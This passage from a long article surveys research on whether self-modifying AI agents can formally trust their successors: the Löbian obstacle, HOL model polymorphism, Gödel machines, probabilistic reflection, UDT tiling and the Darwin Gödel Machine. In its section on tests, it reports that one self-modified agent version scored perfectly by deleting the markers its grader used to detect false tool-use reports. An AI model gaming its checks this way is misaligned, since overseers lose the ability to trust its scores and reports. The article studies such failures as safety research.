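This works only once, because inner HOL lacks the assumption about the cardinal and so cannot repeat the argument. Assuming more cardinals again gives only a finite tower. With n + 1 inaccessible cardinals, outer HOL can trust proofs that assume n of them.

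Model polymorphism leaves the number of cardinals open, much as parametric polymorphism leaves κ open. Take an operating system that can replace itself, and let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and any later versions that it permits, behave safely for t updates. The system installs v only if it has a proof in inner HOL of this statement:

for every t, if there are t nested inaccessible cardinals, then Safe(t, v)

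Fallenstein and Kumar proved in HOL4 that such a proof has the following consequence:

for every t, if there are t + 1 nested inaccessible cardinals, then Safe(t, v)

Trusting the proof uses up one cardinal, but by the time v is running, the original system has also used one of its updates. To show that the original is safe for t + 1 updates, it is enough to show that every version it can install is safe for t, which follows from the second statement if there are t + 1 cardinals. The original system therefore meets the same standard it sets for its replacements, and each replacement can repeat the argument. The proof may construct a different model for each value of t, which is roughly where the name comes from.

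The method still requires assuming that, for every t, there are t nested inaccessible cardinals. Fallenstein and Kumar get this from a Mahlo cardinal, which is an inaccessible cardinal so large that the number of inaccessible cardinals below it equals its own size. Set theorists often assume that a Mahlo cardinal exists, but this assumption is much stronger than anything in ordinary mathematics, and ZFC cannot prove it. The method also keeps the restriction on goals, since it guarantees safety for t updates but not that the system will eventually finish some task.

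The practical work was harder than the theory suggested. The program that builds the links between inner and outer HOL takes about 1,800 lines of code, plus about 1,000 lines of proof. According to MIRI, the most important unexpected difficulties came from HOL's polymorphism, its use of statements that apply to many types of object.

A reviewer for the Open Philanthropy Project pointed out that Fallenstein and Kumar had not verified an actual self-updating program. They also did not seem to have built an executable proof checker inside HOL, which a self-updating program would need to accept or reject a replacement. Soares agreed with this overview and added that the follow-up project was going slowly because HOL itself needed development.

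That project tried to prove a theorem about agents in Botworld, a simulated test environment. In an interview with Creighton for *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI* (2019), Kumar described the proof as a massive undertaking. The team had built much of the necessary infrastructure and had a better idea of what the proof and a prototype agent would require. Fallenstein and Kumar have a machine-checked version of the central trust principle, but Creighton reports no finished agent that uses it.

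### Assertibility and Löb-safe belief

In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, the mathematician Nik Weaver adds a predicate, "assertible", to the agent's theory for statements that have a perfect rational justification. The axioms let the agent infer "A is assertible" from A, but not A from "A is assertible", and the logic does not assume that every statement is either true or false. Such a theory can consistently prove that all its own theorems are assertible. Weaver then lets an agent act on "A is assertible" whenever it may act on A.

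To approve a successor, the first agent must prove that its action makes the goal assertible κ₁ times over ("it is assertible that it is assertible that ..."), the second must prove it assertible κ₂ times over, and so on, with each κ one less than the last. All the agents can then use the same theory and approve their successors forever. But no sequence of ordinary whole numbers can decrease forever, and Weaver concedes that the system is nonstandard. The rule also seems open to procrastination, because an agent may activate a successor as long as the successor will act in some way, and activating another agent counts as acting.

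In standard logics of knowledge and belief, Löb's theorem causes a contradiction once agents can reason about sentences that refer to themselves. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) presents two logics that avoid this by dropping positive introspection, the rule that an agent who believes something also believes that it believes it. In these logics, what an agent knows is still true, and its beliefs are still consistent. But they describe the beliefs of a single agent and give no rule for approving a successor. An agent that relies on formal proof could not drop positive introspection, because whenever a theory such as ZFC proves a statement, it can also prove that the proof exists.

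## How far the problems reach: Gödel machines, probabilistic agents and tested rewrites

Nearly all of these repairs still assume an agent that acts on formal proof. Fallenstein and Soares expect the problems to remain without that assumption, because logic is well suited to reasoning about source code and because similar failures appear in systems that don't use proofs. The first reason is a forecast about how people will build self-improving AI, while the second is a mathematical claim to which other researchers' results are directly relevant.

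### Gödel machines

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is the closest existing design to the paper's model. In *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003), the initial program has two parts. One is an ordinary problem solver, such as any algorithm that learns from rewards, which deals with the outside world. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms about the hardware, the machine's own initial code, the environment and the utility function, which accounts for computing time. It tries candidate rewrites together with proofs until it proves that making a particular rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the code as it is. The machine then makes that rewrite, which may replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher.

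If the machine leaves its code as it is, it keeps searching, so the value of that choice already includes any better rewrite it would have found later. A rewrite that passes the test is therefore better than waiting for another one, which is why Schmidhuber calls it globally optimal. He concedes that the machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove useful, but his examples are pathological environments and utility functions. Fallenstein and Soares argue that the machine must also ignore a slightly altered copy of itself, which is quite an ordinary case.

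In their terms, a Gödel machine is a suggester and a proof check whose fallback is to become another Gödel machine, since doing nothing counts as rewriting itself into an identical program. A later version of their paper has the clearer argument. Suppose machine G1 will by default become G2, which has the same proof searcher, but the suggester proposes G2′, whose proof searcher is slightly different. G1 must prove that G2′ will get at least as much utility as G2. The natural argument is that G2′ will also rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. But that helps only if the theorems G2′ proves are true, and the Löbian obstacle prevents G1 from showing this about a machine that uses G1's own theory.

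The working paper also makes a stranger argument about the fallback of staying unmodified. If the machine's theory were inconsistent, the unmodified machine could prove anything, and its suggester might happen to use a worthless proof to justify the best possible action. G1 cannot rule this out, so it cannot prove that any alternative does better than staying as it is. Schmidhuber's target theorem requires the alternative to have strictly higher utility.

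Under both arguments, a Gödel machine could still rewrite itself in some cases. It could switch to a simple program whose behaviour it can work out directly, if it could also prove that even the best possible result of keeping the old code would be worse, perhaps because a deadline would pass before the old code could do as well. It could also accept successors with weaker theories, which Fallenstein and Soares consider undesirable. But it cannot use a general argument to approve a better proof searcher with the same axioms, and the ability to improve the proof searcher was one of Schmidhuber's main advances over earlier designs.

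### Probabilities instead of proofs

Gödel machines use proofs too, so they are weak evidence that the problems go beyond proof. A logic that assigns probabilities to its sentences is a better test. Alfred Tarski showed that a sufficiently expressive language cannot define truth for its own sentences, because it could then form the sentence "this sentence is not true". MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) presents a way around this by Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. Their language has no predicate for "true", but it does have a symbol for the probability P that the system gives to each sentence. They require, for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b:

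if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1

The system is thus certain of its own probabilities to any precision short of perfect.

Yudkowsky's *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013) illustrates this with the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." If the system gave it 20%, it would be certain that its figure was below 30%, so the sentence would be certainly true and its probability would have to be 1. If it gave 40%, the sentence would be certainly false. Only 30% works, because the system cannot tell whether its own figure is slightly above or below 30%. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that a consistent assignment of this kind exists for the whole language, but it gives no way to compute one. Yudkowsky warned at the time that nobody had shown how a self-modifying agent could use the logic to get past the Löbian obstacle.

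The logic also limits how far a system can trust itself. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* explains that a system that meets the requirement cannot be certain of the general statement that it does so. The stronger result in *reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence and an inner reflection principle* is that such a system cannot assign any positive probability to the claim that its probabilities are both coherent and consistent with a version of the requirement stated inside the language.

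Still, Löb's theorem itself fails here, an observation Demski and colleagues credit to Stuart Armstrong. The probabilistic version of the theorem replaces "T proves φ" with "φ has a probability of at least 90%". A contradiction such as 0 = 1 is enough to show that this version fails. The system can refute 0 = 1, and it can prove that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1, so it can prove that 0 = 1 has a probability below 90%. A false condition implies anything, so the system also proves "if 0 = 1 has a probability of at least 90%, then 0 = 1". If Löb's theorem held, the system would have to prove 0 = 1, but it doesn't. The usual proof breaks down because it moves from "T proves φ" to "T proves that T proves φ", and the probabilistic version of that step loses a tiny amount of certainty.

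This removes an impossibility proof but does not supply an agent that trusts its successors for good reasons. In 2014 Fallenstein applied Christiano's logic to the button problem and found that an agent using it procrastinates in almost the same way as a proof-based agent.

A related construction shows how this can happen without proofs. In *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, the agents consult a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that gives probabilities for the outputs of programs, including programs that consult the oracle. Agent i must press the button if the oracle gives a probability below 1 that a later agent will press it. Otherwise, agent i may press or wait. Let Bᵢ be the claim that agent i or some later agent presses the button, and suppose the oracle gave Bᵢ a probability below 1. The probability that a later agent presses could not be higher, so agent i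 would have to press. But then Bᵢ would be certain, a contradiction. The oracle must therefore give every Bᵢ a probability of 1. Every agent is then free to wait, and the oracle's answers remain consistent with each other even if all of them do.

So Fallenstein and Soares were right about procrastination, at least for ideal reasoners like these two systems, which no computer could run. Procrastination requires only an endless chain of trust and a goal with no deadline. Their case about the Löbian obstacle is weaker, because that obstacle depends on features of proof that a little uncertainty can remove.

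### Trust between moments of one agent

*Understanding Trust*, by Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, takes up Armstrong's observation. It treats an agent as a series of moments, each with one decision to make. An earlier moment trusts a later one if it does not prefer to modify the later one when given the chance. A set of properties tiles, relative to a stated range of possible modifications, if earlier moments of an agent with those properties trust the later ones.

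Their agents follow updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Under UDT, an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning its situation. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that has seen heads gains nothing by paying, but before the toss a commitment to pay was worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45, so a UDT agent pays. An agent that would refuse has a reason to rewrite itself before the toss so that it will pay, which a UDT agent doesn't need to do.

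UDT 1.1 chooses the responses to all possible observations together, so the theorem about one enormous maximisation applies to it. UDT 1.0 chooses each response separately, so the agent still has real later decisions that it must trust, but this can cause coordination failures. Suppose an agent must choose a colour twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between, and knows which round it is in. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. A UDT 1.0 agent that expects to choose red in the other round chooses red in this one too, and so can end up with $5 instead of $10.

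The first theorem for UDT 1.0 simply assumes such failures away. Whenever some policy is at least as good as the agent's own, the agent must also judge each single action in that policy at least as good as its own. Demski and colleagues call this assumption bold and unjustifiable, because the agent then trusts itself only by assuming that its decisions are good. Their second theorem replaces it with five narrower assumptions:

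- Limited Self-Modification: a self-modifying action fixes the response to exactly one other observation, and it cannot force a further self-modification.
- Fine-Grained Fairness: modifying itself is worth exactly as much to the agent as pretending to do so and then taking the later action that the modification would have forced.
- Faith in Joint Argmax: if the later choice comes from working out the best pair of actions, the agent expects it to be worth at least as much as the best pair it could name now.
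- Action Coordination: the agent is certain that the later action that looks best on its own also belongs to the best pair.
- Knowledge of Decision Procedure: the agent is certain that it will choose by UDT 1.0, though it need not know what it will choose.

The proof compares a self-modification with leaving the later choice alone. By the fairness assumption, the modification is worth as much as some pair of ordinary actions, so it is worth no more than the best pair. By the faith assumption, a later choice aimed at the best pair would do just as well. The last two assumptions imply that the agent will make that choice anyway, so it never strictly prefers to modify itself.

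Demski and colleagues are dissatisfied with this theorem too. They call its limits on self-modification severe, and they compare the faith assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before knowing which move it is. The assumption comes close to violating the Vingean principle. It also plays much the same role as the soundness schema in the proof-based model, since both require the parent to assume that its successor's reasoning leads to good results. The theorem also does not rule out procrastination, because an agent can have no wish to modify itself and still never press the button.

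They propose to build a more realistic theory on logical induction, a method for assigning reasonable probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. One difficulty is that UDT relies on the agent's earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything.

A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience: Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, weakens the faith assumption by letting the value the agent expects from its later choice fall short of the value of the best pair by up to ε. It proves that this error does not grow in the course of the argument, so the agent never prefers a modification by more than ε. If the agent faces the decision repeatedly and learns from the rewards, the average error per round tends to zero.

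The follow-up keeps the fairness assumption and the limits on self-modification. It also requires the agent's response to one observation to be independent of its response to another, or one of two substitutes for this condition. The first substitute guarantees trust only within a set of situations that may exclude the best policy. The second requires the agent to try every relevant pair of actions infinitely often, though ever more rarely. A guarantee about average error is also weak when a single mistake could be fatal. An agent that erred badly in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on would do so infinitely many times, yet its average error would still tend to zero.

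### Tests and proof-carrying changes

A simpler alternative to proof is to test the new version. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues presented in 2025, keeps Schmidhuber's idea of a program that rewrites itself but replaces proofs with scores on coding benchmarks. It starts with a single coding agent built on a fixed language model. The agent edits its own code, including its tools and working methods, and the system tests each result on programming problems and archives the versions that work. Later rounds can start from any archived version, because a mediocre one sometimes leads to excellent ones. The system's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages.

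Selecting rewrites by test score needs no soundness schema, so the Löbian obstacle does not arise. A version that put off every task would score zero and be rejected. But a good score is evidence only about the kind of problem in the test, and only if the new version has not cheated. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the system to try to reduce how often agents falsely reported using a tool. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring program used to detect false reports.

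Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, argues for proofs instead. Programs that can modify their own interpreter have existed for decades, but researchers largely abandoned them because nobody could reason about what they would do. Amin thinks this has changed because proof checkers have become practical for large programs and language models can now propose a modification together with a proof about it. A small trusted "gate" checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the model. The model and the gate are essentially Fallenstein and Soares's suggester and proof check.

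In Amin's main example, a proposed change lets a number act as a function that multiplies, so applying 2 to 3 and 4 gives 24. The gate accepts the change because it comes with a proof that existing behaviour stays the same, so that 1 + 2, for example, still gives 3. It rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because no such proof exists. The system can modify the gate's rules, but only through another gate one level up.

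The system doesn't have to prove its own soundness because its designers simply trust the proof checker, the core of the proof assistant Lean, which stays outside the system. However, this gate admits only additions. A self-improving agent often has to change existing behaviour, and it is much harder to state and prove that a change is an improvement than that everything old still works. Amin leaves open which combinations of system and gate are impossible in principle.

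### Whether self-improvement needs proof

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Bill Hibbard objects that proofs about the world rest on assumed probabilities. The objection extends to the agent's own hardware, because an agent must assume that its memory is reliable even to compute a correlation among its past observations. Hibbard adds that AI's recent successes came from a shift from logic to statistical learning. But a proof about source code assumes much less than a proof about the world, mainly that the hardware runs the code correctly, so his objection limits what such a proof can guarantee but doesn't make it worthless.

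Hibbard also argues that the Löbian obstacle disappears in a finite universe, where an agent needs only a theory about finitely many things. Such a theory is consistent, and it has too few numbers to label all its possible proofs, so it cannot express the claim that Gödel's theorem shows to be unprovable. But the parent needs to prove that whatever its successor proves is true, and a theory that cannot refer to all proofs cannot state this general claim. The parent could check every case instead, but there are far too many, and the Vingean principle also rules out such checking.

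A critic with experience in program verification raised a different objection in an online exchange. The critic argued that people predict their own behaviour well enough without running into Löb's theorem, and that engineers routinely prove facts about programs even though no method works for every program. An AI can also, on this view, choose a successor that is easy to analyse. It could, for example, group the states of the world into finitely many classes and check every possible transition between them.

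The defender replied that the obstacle arises when an AI needs a general argument that its successors will be safe, not because particular programs are too hard to analyse. The first AI in a long series has to approve a design process whose millionth product will be far beyond its understanding. It cannot trace that program's loops and variables, so it has to show in general that each AI builds only safe successors. The critic asked for a concrete example, but the defender could offer only toy models, since nobody could yet write down a real self-improving AI.

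The defender also agreed that ordinary human reasoning escapes Löb's theorem, but doubted that it is reliable enough. If a computer emulation of a person tried to become superintelligent through a billion small changes to its own mind, the defender expected it either to end up broken or with different values, or to stop early for lack of confidence. To keep the total risk below 1% over a billion changes, the average risk per change must be below about one in 100 billion. Showing this by independent trials alone would take about 300 billion trials of each change without a failure. The critic had pointed out elsewhere that statistical verification can do much better than independent trials, but the defender did not see how such methods would extend to a distant successor with vastly more computing power.

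This argument has less force if an AI needs only a few large rewrites and people check each one, because such an AI could tolerate a much higher risk per rewrite. Another participant in the debate suggested avoiding the problem by keeping the learning algorithm fixed while the system it trains becomes very capable. A researcher who works on tiling answered that nobody knows how to rule out such a system containing agents with their own views on self-improvement. The same researcher has nevertheless lost interest in the proof-based approach, and now thinks proving that a system as a whole keeps certain safety properties is more promising than demanding a proof of safety for every action.
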